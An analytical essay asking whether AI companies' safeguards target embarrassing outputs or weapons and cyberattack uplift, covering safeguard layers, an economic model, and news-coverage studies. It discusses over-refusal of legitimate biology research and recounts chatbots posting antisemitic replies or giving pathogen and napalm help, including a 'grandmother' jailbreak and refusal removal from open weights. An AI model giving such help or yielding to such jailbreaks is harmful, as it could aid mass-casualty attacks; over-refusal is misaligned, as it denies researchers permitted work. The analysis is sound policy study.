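# Do AI safeguards follow headlines or expected harm?

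## The two classes of harm and the claim about them

A safeguard is any measure an AI company uses to stop its chatbot from giving harmful help, such as training the model to refuse, blocking certain requests with software, monitoring use, banning accounts or limiting who gets access. Some safeguards target outputs that embarrass the company in the press, such as slurs, sexual content or political bias. Others target technical help that could contribute to a mass-casualty weapon or a serious cyberattack. Critics have long complained that developers work hardest on the embarrassing outputs, because those make news, and neglect the dangerous ones.

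Two events from the summer of 2025 illustrate the contrast. On 8 July Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X, posted antisemitic replies in public threads, one of which recommended Adolf Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate". Users shared images of the replies that xAI deleted, and ekriti.gr's *Έλον Μασκ* (2025) reprinted some of these users' posts. xAI switched off Grok's replies that evening. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company apologised later that week and traced the fault to an update that had restored discarded instructions and was live for 16 hours.

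Around the same time, hundreds of people were asking ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, how to make poisons and biological weapons. Pearl's (2026) *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* summarises the Wall Street Journal investigation that uncovered this. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* describes one case in which users asked how to engineer a vaccine-resistant measles variant and ChatGPT answered. The chats were private, and OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. The public heard about it roughly a year later.

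Anyone who saw a picture of the Grok replies could judge them at a glance, but it takes a specialist to judge an answer about a pathogen, and specialists who find a bad one have reason to keep it quiet. An AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a chatbot before release, and the chatbot gave him a plan for modifying a pathogen and releasing it in a transit system. He told the New York Times about the plan, and The Star also ran the article, as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Relman asked the Times to withhold the pathogen's name, and a confidentiality agreement kept him from naming the chatbot.

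The Grok replies are headline-prone harm, meaning harm from outputs that are easy to screenshot and report. The measles answer falls under catastrophic-uplift harm, meaning mass-scale harm made more likely by a model's technical help with weapons or cyberattacks. The cyber part of that class has grown quickly. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack. It named malicious users as one of the dangers its safeguards have to cover.

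Uplift is how much further a person gets with the model than with the tools and information they already had. Pearl mentions Boko Haram fighters who reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, then used them in an attack. A good book on motocross would probably have helped them as much, so the uplift was small even though the attack was real. Uplift also depends on the baseline. When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, assesses weapons risk, it counts only harm beyond what attackers could have done with the sorts of tools available in 2023.

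Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the ways it can happen. For uplift, the relevant probability is the difference that the model makes:

expected uplift harm = sum over attack routes of (probability with the model − probability without it) × size

To take an invented example, if chatbots raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000, the expected harm would be ten extra deaths a year. Press salience, the amount of news attention a kind of harm attracts, may be unrelated to its expected harm.

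### What a request passes through

A request to a commercial chatbot passes through its safeguards in a rough order. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes most of them, and other developers' safeguards differ in detail.

The first safeguards apply to the user's account. Users have to accept a usage policy, and Anthropic advises companies that build products on Claude to make customers sign up, to attach a scrambled user ID to each request so that Anthropic can trace violations, and to warn, slow down or suspend repeat offenders. These measures apply whatever the user asks about.

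Next, the request goes to classifiers, which are separate models that flag or block requests or answers in a given harm category. Anthropic runs several at once, each for one kind of violation. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the reply. A different check compares the digital fingerprint (a hash) of each uploaded image with databases of known child sexual abuse material.

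The request then reaches the model, where the main safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. This training is also general, since the same process covers racist jokes, phishing emails and nerve agents. Developers have recently tried to make it more precise. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra answers harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones.

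Developers also give the model standing written instructions, called a system prompt, and a few lines in it can greatly weaken the model's safeguards. xAI blamed the Grok episode on lines that included one telling the chatbot not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". According to NBC News reporting cited in MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*, Grok had answered a question about Jewish people in Hollywood before the update by criticising antisemitic myths. Long conversations can also wear down refusals. Herald Business reports that ChatGPT refused to give one user a napalm recipe, then supplied it when the user asked for it the way a grandmother used to read it at bedtime. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards like this is called a jailbreak.

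Classifiers may check the answer again before the user sees it, and here Anthropic treats one category differently from the rest. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes measures it added in May 2025 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons alone. Classifiers trained on those weapons monitor requests and answers and block in real time. Users with a legitimate need can get an exemption after manual vetting. Outsiders who find a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, can collect between $1,500 and $26,000.

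The reasoning behind this design is specific to uplift. Anthropic expects that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon, so the system has to prevent sustained help but can tolerate a single leaked answer. Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker against threats where a little guidance is enough. With embarrassment, one bad reply causes the whole harm once someone has a screenshot of it. A safeguard that lets one request in a thousand through could therefore be quite good at preventing weapons development but close to useless at preventing embarrassment.

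Some safeguards act after a conversation ends. Anthropic runs slower, stronger classifiers over past traffic, summarizes each account's activity to catch patterns that aren't visible in any single chat, monitors hacker forums and closes accounts. In September 2026 it announced that it had blocked scientists whose work with Claude could have supported biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026).

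Most of these layers run on the developer's servers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the classifiers and monitoring, and Pearl notes that techniques also exist for removing the refusals.

Effort is easier to assign to a type of harm when it goes into a single-category safeguard than into a general one. A developer that builds a classifier for biological weapons has plainly spent money on preventing harm from them. An hour of refusal training is much harder to assign, because it may reduce both slurs and poison recipes.

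### "Safety theater"

The complaint developed on internet forums about catastrophic risk from AI, when image generators such as DALL-E and Stable Diffusion were new. One essayist there called public-facing content filters "safety theater", comparing them to the showy cleaning routines of the COVID-19 pandemic, which the essayist blamed for reducing public trust in health authorities. The essayist argued, roughly, that when a company releases a model and blocks some prompts in the name of safety, the blocked ability is still in the model, and someone else will soon release a copy without the filter. On this view, the filter shifts blame away from the company but does little about the danger, and a company that truly feared the ability would not have released the model.

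The essayist also argued that filters hide the model's faults from people who might otherwise notice and fix them. In the essayist's view, members of the public who repeatedly encounter censorship labelled as safety come to dismiss everyone who works on AI safety, including those who worry about human extinction. The essayist advised keeping unwanted material out of the training data where possible, and admitting openly when the real reason for a filter is legal liability.

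Another forum user went further, claiming that safety staff at OpenAI had deliberately blurred "brand safety", the protection of the company's image, with the prevention of catastrophe because it won them influence inside the company. The commenter offered no documents, and others in the discussion doubted the motive. One pointed out that researchers cannot test long-term dangers directly, so they run small experiments on whatever harms they can study and describe them in the same terms as the larger ones. Another said that the people who do the detailed content filtering at AI companies are mostly not the people who work on catastrophic risk. There was less dispute that Claude gives users much the same explanation when it refuses to write an erotic story as when it refuses to provide a recipe for plague.

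At first the complaint compared filters with work on AI systems that might themselves become dangerous, and weapons advice was a side issue. That is understandable, because when ChatGPT launched, OpenAI found its models weak in biology and chemistry and was not especially concerned about misuse, Herald Business reports. Filtering rude text took little away from biological defence while the models seemed to pose little biological risk. Demonstrations soon made the worry about weapons concrete. In an early experiment described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and named DNA suppliers unlikely to screen orders. In 2023 the geneticist Kevin Esvelt followed ChatGPT's instructions for assembling a pathogen until he had a box of test tubes holding the unassembled pieces, which a colleague took to a White House meeting.

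### The case for guarding against offence

Defenders of the filters reply that offensive and sexual outputs harm real people now, while much of the feared uplift is conjecture. Even on the forums where the complaint arose, one commenter cited a bot built on the language model GPT-3, which users had manipulated into threatening people with violence, as convincing evidence that such models need some filtering.

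Developers concede much of the argument that AI's contribution to CBRN weapons is conjectural. Anthropic's report on its weapons safeguards describes the possibility of AI helping individuals obtain and use them as "not yet empirically established". There have been a few dozen biological attacks since 1970, nearly all small. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared building a virus to reassembling a Swiss watch. Research partly funded by AI companies found that chatbots teach novices some laboratory skills but don't help much with the job as a whole.

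Other evidence points the opposite way. ChatGPT outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory knowledge, and a physician arrested in India had, according to police, consulted ChatGPT while trying to extract ricin. Neither example settles much, because the test measured what the model knows rather than what a beginner can do with it, and OpenAI says the physician asked for information that was already online. The bioweapons expert Jens Kuhn made the more specific claim that experienced actors struggle less with making a virus than with turning it into a weapon, and that chats about delivery could help them do that. If he is right, researchers who run trials on novices are measuring uplift in the wrong people.

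"Conjecture" fits cyber harm less well, because OpenAI's testers watched Astra's attack on the browser succeed. It is still uncertain how often criminals would get that kind of help and what they would do with it.

### Harms with identifiable victims

The defenders' best examples fit neither class well. Around the start of 2026, Grok was producing sexualised images of real people, including children, at users' request. Masnick and Bode write in *grok* that police have since arrested several people and a number of victims have sued. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes an investigation that found such material still on the platform in June. These images are as easy for a newspaper to report as a slur, but they also injure a particular person even if no newspaper reports them.

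For comparison, *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the chatbot criticised its own maker for the company he kept on X. The reply was newsworthy and embarrassed xAI, but it would be hard to name anyone it injured.

Child sexual abuse material, non-consensual sexual images and encouragement of self-harm therefore belong in a separate group, identifiable-victim harms, in which an output or its use injures a specific person. Headline-prone harm in the narrow sense is what remains, chiefly offensive text, consensual erotica and political bias. The forum essayist had already made a similar exception, acknowledging that most people accept filters on child pornography and on private information obtained without consent.

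Safeguards for identifiable-victim harms also work differently. A hash check finds copies of images that investigators already know about, so it cannot catch a picture a model has just generated. For self-harm, a flat refusal may be the wrong response. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, so that Claude would talk to people in distress instead of shutting the conversation down.

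Some harms in each class resemble those in the other. Hateful replies can harm a named user as well as a group. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the alarming questions to ChatGPT concerned poisons, and a poisoner may intend to harm one person, whereas a pandemic would have millions of victims.

### The four links in the complaint

With those harms set apart, the complaint comes down to a chain of four claims:

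1. The press covers embarrassing outputs more than it covers uplift.
2. Uplift carries more expected harm than embarrassing outputs do.
3. Developers' effort follows the press.
4. Moving effort from embarrassing outputs to uplift would reduce total harm.

The claim about coverage can be checked by counting, though what there is to count depends partly on what companies make public. No US law requires them to disclose dangerous conversations, and the five cases behind Anthropic's September announcement are known because it chose to publish them (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The claim about expected harm depends on small probabilities that nobody has measured well, and on how harms are classified. Counting abuse images as mere embarrassment makes the headline-prone class look less harmful than it is, and press-driven effort look more wasteful than it is.

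The claim that developers follow the press is about causes, so a match between news stories and safeguards would not prove it. A company has its own reasons to fear embarrassment, since it bears that harm itself but shares the harm of a catastrophe with everyone else. It also has reasons unrelated to the press to restrict biology requests less. According to the Journal investigation, as summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI executives told staff that models should not refuse too often, because refusals hinder health researchers. Blocking legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones is called over-refusal, and it is a major drawback of strict classifiers.

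The last claim does not follow from the other three. Even if uplift is the larger danger, the next hour of work might avert more harm elsewhere, depending on how much the developer has already done in each area and how well the available safeguards work. A company whose classifiers already stop most weapons requests might do more good by spending its next month on abuse images, even if an engineered pandemic would be far worse. A company with no weapons classifier would probably do more good by working on weapons requests first.

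## Why effort might follow headlines: theory and evidence from other fields

A developer can know that uplift is the larger danger and still spend most of its safety effort on embarrassing outputs, because those outputs do more harm to the developer itself.

When a chatbot posts something offensive, users notice within minutes, and screenshots show which chatbot was responsible. The damage falls mostly on the developer, which loses customers and has to spend time apologising. Some of the developer's loss is not a loss to society, because a customer who switches to a rival chatbot only moves a subscription from one company to another. The developer can therefore lose more from the embarrassment than society as a whole does.

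AI contributions to attacks are rare, so a developer could go for years without finding out whether its safeguards had prevented one. They are also hard to trace, because an attacker may have used textbooks, a search engine and several chatbots, and police would struggle to work out what each of them added. Most of the harm would fall on victims, hospitals and governments that have no dealings with the developer. As an invented example, suppose AI uplift would cause 300 units of harm a year, investigators could trace one case in three to the developer, and the developer would bear a fifth of the harm in those cases. Its expected loss would be 300 × 1/3 × 1/5 = 20 units a year.

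Rarity also affects what safety staff can show their managers. A team working on slurs can count user complaints every week and show that they are falling, but a team working on pathogens has only its test results, because complete success means that no incidents occur.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 10 units of safety effort to divide between headline-prone harm and uplift. All the numbers here are invented. The loss that remains in a category after e units of effort is

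remaining loss = L × exp(−0.3 × e)

where L is the yearly loss with no effort at all. This formula has diminishing returns built in, since each unit of effort removes about 26% of whatever loss is left. With no effort, headline-prone harm would cost the developer 100 and uplift would cost it 20. Society as a whole would lose 30 from headline-prone harm and 300 from uplift.

The developer does best for itself by shifting effort until one more unit would prevent the same loss in either category. With this formula, that happens when the remaining losses are equal, which gives

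e(headline) − e(uplift) = ln(L(headline) / L(uplift)) / 0.3

For the developer's own losses, the difference is ln(100/20) / 0.3, or about 5.4, so the developer puts 7.7 units of effort into headline-prone harm and 2.3 into uplift. For society's losses, the difference is ln(30/300) / 0.3, or about −7.7, so the best split is 1.2 units for headline-prone harm and 8.8 for uplift. Society loses about 153 units under the developer's split and about 42 under the best one.

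The split depends only on the ratio of the two losses. That ratio is 5 to 1 for the developer and 1 to 10 for society, a 50-fold difference. A factor of 3.3 arises because headlines hurt the developer more than they hurt society (100 against 30), and the remaining factor of 15 arises because the developer bears only a fifteenth of the loss from uplift. The table shows the effect of removing each distortion separately.

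| Losses the developer acts on (headline-prone / uplift) | Effort on headline-prone harm | Effort on uplift | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 20 (its own losses) | 7.7 | 2.3 | 153 |
| 30 / 20 (headlines hurt it no more than they hurt society) | 5.7 | 4.3 | 87 |
| 100 / 300 (it bears the full cost of uplift) | 3.2 | 6.8 | 50 |
| 30 / 300 (society's losses) | 1.2 | 8.8 | 42 |

With these numbers, press coverage causes less of the damage than the complaint suggests. If the developer lost its special fear of headlines, society would still lose 87 units, because outsiders would still bear the losses from attacks. If the developer bore those losses itself, it would get close to the best split even if it feared headlines as much as before.

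The total budget matters as well. With 20 units and the same priorities, the developer would put 12.7 into headline-prone harm and 7.3 into uplift, and society would lose about 34 units, compared with 42 when a developer divides 10 units optimally. A developer with lopsided priorities could therefore still be better defended against weapons misuse than a rival with better priorities but a smaller budget.

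The example also assumes that each unit of effort protects against only one kind of harm. Refusal training probably protects somewhat against both, in which case a lopsided split would do less damage than the table shows.

### What could reverse the split

A catastrophe that investigators traced to a chatbot could destroy the chatbot's developer. If fear of this raised the developer's own loss from uplift from 20 to 100, it would divide its effort evenly. But no company can lose more than it is worth. For a company worth $100 billion, an attack that costs society $1 trillion is no worse than one that costs $100 billion, so the fear of ruin gives it no extra reason to prevent the largest attacks. The fear also shrinks in proportion to the chance that nobody will trace the attack.

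The people who run the company may care about the victims. In the example, outsiders bear 280 of the 300 units of loss from uplift. If managers gave those 280 units about 29% of the weight they give the company's own losses, the uplift loss they acted on would reach 100, which is again enough for an even split. Many people who work on AI safety entered the field because they feared catastrophe, so that weight doesn't seem unrealistic for some companies. Anthropic's decision to build its strictest classifiers for CBRN weapons alone would be odd for a developer with losses of 100 and 20, but we can't tell from the decision alone whether conviction or some other pressure led to it.

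Liability would make the developer pay for more of the damage, but only if victims can show what the chatbot contributed. The developer's loss was small to begin with because that contribution is hard to trace. Courts also cannot collect more than the company has.

Some categories are easier to defend than others because blocking them causes less over-refusal. Hardly any customer needs a recipe for a nerve agent, so a developer can block such requests without losing much business, whereas a strict filter on politics or erotica annoys many paying adults. Suppose that each unit of effort on uplift is therefore twice as effective, which changes 0.3 to 0.6 in the formula for that category. The developer still puts about 2.3 units into uplift. More effective protection makes each early unit more valuable but leaves less harm for later units to prevent, and the two effects cancel almost exactly.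 The loss to society falls from 153 to about 78 because the same effort prevents more harm. The advantage is smaller in biology, where a question about a virus may well come from a vaccine researcher.

The press could also turn to weapons and hacking, as it did in 2026, and fear of headlines would then push effort toward safeguards against uplift. Governments can demand safeguards that no customer asks for, although their priorities may follow the news too.

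### Attention and public money

It is difficult to show that news coverage changes what governments do, because serious problems attract both coverage and money. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) addressed this problem in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* by looking at what else was in the news when a disaster struck.

They give the example of two storms in India. One killed 250 people and affected 40,000 when there was little other news, and American television covered it. Two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released American relief. About a year later, in May 1999, a storm killed 278 people and affected 40,000 on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no US government relief.

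Eisensee and Strömberg then compared 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to about 19% of them, and the evening news covered about 10%. They measured competing news by the dates of the Olympic Games and by the number of minutes broadcasts spent on their top three stories over the 40 days after each disaster. Neither measure is obviously related to how badly disaster victims in other countries need help.

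A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to get relief than one at another time. It needed three times the death toll to have the same chance of relief. Between the quietest and busiest news periods in the sample, the death toll needed for the same chance of relief rose about sixfold.

A big news event might distract officials as well as television editors. To check for this, Eisensee and Strömberg excluded the Olympics that had become political disputes, such as those of 1980 and 1984, and separately excluded the busiest third of news periods in each year. The estimated effects stayed about the same size, although the second check left too little data for precise estimates.

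On average across all disasters, coverage had a modest effect, raising the chance of relief by at most about 16 percentage points. For borderline disasters, which made the news only when there was little other news, the estimate was around 70 points, with a large margin of error. The worst disasters got relief regardless of what was on television, and most small ones never did. Need also mattered, as a tenfold increase in deaths raised the chance of relief by about 10 points.

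News editors strongly favoured some kinds of disaster over others. A food shortage had to kill nearly 39,000 people for every person killed by a volcanic eruption to get the same expected coverage. Starvation is slow, and there is little to film. A disaster in Africa had to kill about 45 times as many people as one in Europe for the same expected coverage.

Three other political scientists also linked news coverage to US disaster relief. They estimated that each New York Times story about a foreign disaster went with more than half a million dollars of extra relief, after allowing for the disaster's size and other factors, according to Marginal Revolution's *What determines foreign aid after a disaster?* (2005). This evidence is weaker because the newspaper may have written more about disasters that were worse in ways the data did not capture.

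Disaster relief involves one-off decisions, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a comparison in 1987 that covers a whole organisation's priorities over many years. The EPA's administrator asked about 75 of its managers and experts to rank 31 environmental problems by four kinds of risk: cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, and economic damage such as corroded buildings. In EPA Journal (1987), Frederick Allen, who took part, compared their rankings with opinion polls from 1984 to 1986.

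The public worried most about chemical waste disposal, while the experts rated hazardous waste sites a medium or low risk. The experts considered indoor air pollution and chemicals in consumer products serious threats to health, but these came tenth and eleventh out of 15 in the polls. Global warming came last in the polls, although the experts ranked it high for ecological damage. In one poll, 76% called chemical waste disposal one of the most serious environmental problems, but only 16% thought there was toxic waste close enough to their home to threaten their health, which suggests that people were not simply generalising from their own experience.

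Morgenstern, who directed the office that ran the comparison, writes in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (1987) that the EPA's spending matched public opinion polls more closely than its own experts' risk rankings. The agency put a lot of effort into waste sites and leaking underground tanks, and little into indoor air, radon and pesticides.

This isn't simple proof that the agency followed public alarm. The experts measured the risks that remained after existing controls, so a problem could look small because the agency had spent heavily on it. Morgenstern gives water pollution from factories as an example, but says hazardous waste looked fairly safe even without much past spending. The experts also relied on judgement to fill large gaps in the data. And much of the EPA's agenda came from Congress, which wrote detailed goals into nine major laws and held the agency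 to them. If public alarm moved the money, it probably did so largely through legislation.

The rankings also left out how easily the agency could reduce each risk. Morgenstern still suspected that money would do more good in the neglected areas, because the first actions taken on any problem tend to be the most cost-effective. The worked example relies on the same assumption of diminishing returns. The EPA Science Advisory Board later set up a committee of 39 outside experts to review the comparison. The agency did not immediately reallocate its resources in response to the original report.

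### How a scare feeds itself

Allen attributed the gap between experts and the public partly to some risks being more dramatic and partly to some being easier to blame on someone. People can usually blame a company for a waste dump, whereas indoor air pollution comes from many familiar sources that people also find useful. This explanation fits embarrassing AI outputs well, since they are vivid and easy to blame on the developer.

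Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, described how a worry grows. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. When someone voices a fear, others who know little about the subject take it as evidence that the danger is real, and some who privately doubt it keep quiet to avoid looking callous. Each person who speaks up makes the danger come to mind more easily, which persuades more people. Activists and companies can start this process deliberately.

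Their main example is Love Canal, a chemical dump in New York State on which a town had built a school and houses. After residents began to campaign in 1978, the national news covered the story for two years and the government moved hundreds of families out. The EPA had already begun drafting a law on waste sites, but Kuran and Sunstein consider the publicity crucial to its passage in 1980. By 1994, Congress had given the resulting clean-up programme, Superfund, $13.6 billion. According to Kuran and Sunstein, follow-up studies found no abnormal pattern of illness among the residents. Morgenstern listed Superfund among the programmes that took much of the EPA's effort while addressing a comparatively low risk.

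Kuran and Sunstein say they chose their cases to illustrate the theory. They did not collect a sample of scares to measure how often alarm exceeded what the evidence supported, or how often a campaign drew attention to a real danger that officials had ignored. They accept that campaigns often draw attention to such dangers. Their cases show that a cascade can misdirect money, but not how often this happens.

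The theory also allows for strong public concern about weapons, because a plague engineered with a chatbot's help would be extremely dramatic and frightening. After TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, rumours of terrorism spread although no evidence pointed to a bomb. A White House commission proposed extra airport security within 45 days, and the measures that followed cost taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year. Kuran and Sunstein think these measures may even have caused deaths by persuading some travellers to drive instead. A single frightening incident involving a chatbot and a pathogen could similarly lead developers to overspend on weapons safeguards or block a lot of legitimate biology.

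### From governments to companies

None of these studies observed a company dividing up a safety budget. The nearest case is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 the television programme *60 Minutes* publicised a campaign group's estimate that Alar would cause cancer in about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000. By then schools had stopped serving apples and Washington State's apple industry was losing at least $125 million over six months. Growers begged the manufacturer, Uniroyal, to withdraw Alar, and Uniroyal stopped selling it in the United States even though the EPA had already published its lower estimate. Kuran and Sunstein think Uniroyal mainly wanted to avoid a costly legal fight over a ban. They also acknowledge that other scientists defended the original alarm.

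Uniroyal's customers pressed it to act because the publicity was costing them sales. A business that builds a customer-service bot on an AI developer's model could put the same pressure on that developer after the bot gives an offensive reply. The business has less reason to complain about an answer that helped a stranger with a pathogen, and it will probably never hear about that answer.

Companies do pay for some risks without any publicity. An article in the policy magazine Regulation (1991) estimated that American employers paid over $100 billion a year in extra wages for dangerous work, because workers who know a job is risky demand more money for it. Workers can do this because employers need their labor. The people an engineered virus would infect have no contract with the AI developer and nothing to withhold from it.

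Publicity can also increase what a company owes. In the mid-1990s, about 40 years after the dumping at Love Canal ended, the parent company of the firm responsible agreed to pay $98 million to New York State and $129 million to the federal government. If Kuran and Sunstein are right about the health evidence, that liability reflected public alarm more than harm. Making AI developers liable would not necessarily direct their effort to the worst dangers either.

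In other ways, companies differ enough from governments that the evidence may not carry over. A disaster declaration is a quick decision that initially let the ambassador spend only $25,000, whereas a weapons classifier takes a team of engineers and has to run on every request. Most disasters that reached American television appeared there on only one day. Coverage that brief might get a developer to change a system prompt, but it seems less likely to change what its researchers work on for the next year. A developer can also find out what its users are asking by reading their conversations instead of the news. That should weaken the part of a cascade in which people learn from each other's fears, but it doesn't reduce the fear of looking bad.

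Eisensee and Strömberg could not tell why coverage led to relief. Voters may have lobbied for it, politicians may have wanted credit for a visible response, or officials may have taken the coverage as a sign that the public cared. The wish for credit seems most likely to apply to a company, but a company would get as much credit for announcing a safeguard as for building a good one.

An equivalent study of AI developers would need many similar failures, some made public on busy news days and others on quiet ones, and records of what each developer spent afterwards. Eisensee and Strömberg had data on thousands of disasters and a public record of every relief decision. AI companies have had far fewer public failures, and they rarely publish what they spend on each kind of harm.

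## Which AI harms the press reports: news counts and incident databases

The complaint's first claim, that the press covers embarrassing outputs more than uplift, is hard to check because researchers who count news stories have used categories that mix the two. Their counts do show that most news about AI risk between 2022 and 2024 concerned neither, and was largely about jobs, deception, privacy and discrimination.

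*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) counts the AI risks that English-language news outlets in 27 countries reported. The researchers searched GDELT, a database that tracks online news worldwide, for articles from January 2022 to October 2024 containing any of 41 terms, including "chatbot", "deepfake", "driverless car" and "weapons system". From about 1.2 million results, they kept only articles from national outlets with a rating for political bias, then lost most of the remaining articles to paywalls and dead links. Of the 42,853 articles left, 43% came from the United States.

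OpenAI's GPT-4o then picked out the articles that described effects of AI and summarised each harm in one sentence, which gave 47,731 harms from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these by hand, starting from a list of risks drawn from government and company policies and adding 16 categories for harms that did not fit. GPT-4o sorted the rest, but it often disagreed with the hand sorting, so the researchers reported results only for the six broad categories where it had correctly placed at least 70% of the hand-sorted harms.

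Societal risks, mainly to the economy and to politics, appeared in 50.6% of the articles. Legal and rights-related risks, mainly privacy and discrimination, appeared in 32.9%. Cognitive risks, such as relying too much on AI, came third at 14.2%, followed by content safety at 8.3%, existential risks at 7.2% and environmental risks at 1.9%. (The paper's abstract lists content safety ahead of cognitive risks, but the figures put it behind.)

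Content safety covers embarrassing outputs as well as weapons, with examples ranging from sexually harassing messages and fake nude images of Taylor Swift to instructions for building chemical or biological weapons. Cyberattacks fall under legal risks, along with copyright and privacy. The six-way ranking therefore can't show which of the complaint's two classes got more coverage.

The 1,060 harms that the researchers sorted by hand are more useful, because they used narrower categories.

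| Category | Harms | Share of sample | Class it mostly resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic risks | 140 | 13.2% | Neither |
| Discrimination and bias | 37 | 3.5% | Partly headline-prone |
| Hate and toxicity | 16 | 1.5% | Headline-prone |
| Violence and extremism, including weapons | 12 | 1.1% | Partly uplift |
| Criminal activities, including cyberattacks | 11 | 1.0% | Partly uplift |
| Sexual content without consent | 7 | 0.7% | Identifiable victims |
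| Harm to children | 2 | 0.2% | Identifiable victims |

Of the 30 categories of harm, hate and toxicity ranked 20th, violence and extremism 22nd and criminal activities 23rd. If only hate and toxicity counts as headline-prone, the headline-prone class has 16 harms, compared with 23 for the two categories that contain uplift, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If all of discrimination and bias also counts, the class has 53 harms, more than twice as many as the uplift categories.

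Both comparisons are imprecise. The discrimination and bias category covers any unequal treatment or portrayal of social groups, which includes much more than offensive chatbot replies. The 23 is also too high, because those two categories include incitement to violence, military uses of AI and other online crime. One of the violence examples is a chatbot called Sarai that encouraged a man to kill Queen Elizabeth but gave him no technical help.

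### Six countries and a different set of categories

The same team repeated the study with different categories in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). They covered the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa over the same period, again using GDELT and GPT-4o. They found 12,385 articles that described at least one harm, nearly two-thirds of them American.

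This time they used the MIT AI Risk Repository, which groups the risks from 56 existing lists into seven domains. The researchers sorted 300 harms by hand to check GPT-4o, and its classifications matched theirs far more often than in the other study. The table gives the percentage of articles in each country that covered each domain, with a pooled figure calculated from the article counts. An article could cover several domains.

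| Risk domain | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 | 36 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 | 33 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 | 20 |
| AI system safety and failures | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 | 19 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 | 19 |
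| Privacy and security | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 | 15 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

Misuse got more coverage than discrimination and toxicity in all six countries and was the most covered domain in four of them. This doesn't necessarily contradict the complaint, because the misuse domain combines weapons and cyberattacks with disinformation campaigns, surveillance, scams, cheating and humiliating sexual images.

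The repository also splits stories about weapons between two domains. An article about someone using AI to develop a weapon belongs under misuse, while one about a model having dangerous abilities, including weapons development, belongs under system safety. GPT-4o sorted the harms into the repository's narrower subcategories, one of which covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The researchers published only the totals for the seven domains, so the count for that subcategory, which would be most relevant to the complaint, is missing.

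Their comparison of American outlets also gives some information about what the articles covered. Using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, they found that 43.1% of articles in right-leaning outlets covered misuse, against 36.2% in left-leaning ones. For discrimination and toxicity, the figures were 36.1% and 24.9%. Right-leaning outlets covered socioeconomic and environmental risks less, at 25.7% against 36.7%.

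Many of the right-leaning articles on misuse accused the government of using AI to suppress conservative views or to "make AI woke". Some right-leaning articles on discrimination complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets warned that AI could spread far-right material and reported the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after facial recognition software misidentified her. Very few of their articles on misuse mentioned AI advising terrorists on biological weapons.

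Some coverage of political bias, one of the headline-prone harms, was counted here as misuse. This gives the complaint some support, because part of what looks like coverage of dangerous misuse was an argument about politics. The size of that part is unknown, since the researchers gave examples of the language but did not count how often it appeared. The right-leaning group was also small, at about 460 articles, and three websites supplied roughly three-quarters of it. Those outlets did cover catastrophe in their stories on system safety, which centred on AI causing mass harm or human extinction.

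Both studies cover AI of every kind, including driverless cars and military systems, so the shares might look different for chatbots alone. They also leave out most paywalled articles and everything not in English. They count a brief mention the same as a front-page investigation, and their categories don't record whether an article blamed a particular developer. This matters because a story about one chatbot's offensive reply can drive customers away from its developer, while a story about automation and jobs is unlikely to drive them away from any one AI company.

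### How a harm gets into an incident database

A developer deciding where to put its safety effort probably cares less about total coverage than about the chance that a given bad output will become a story. Incident databases, which are public lists of AI failures, collect individual cases, but most of those cases come from the news, so the databases are a poor way to estimate this chance.

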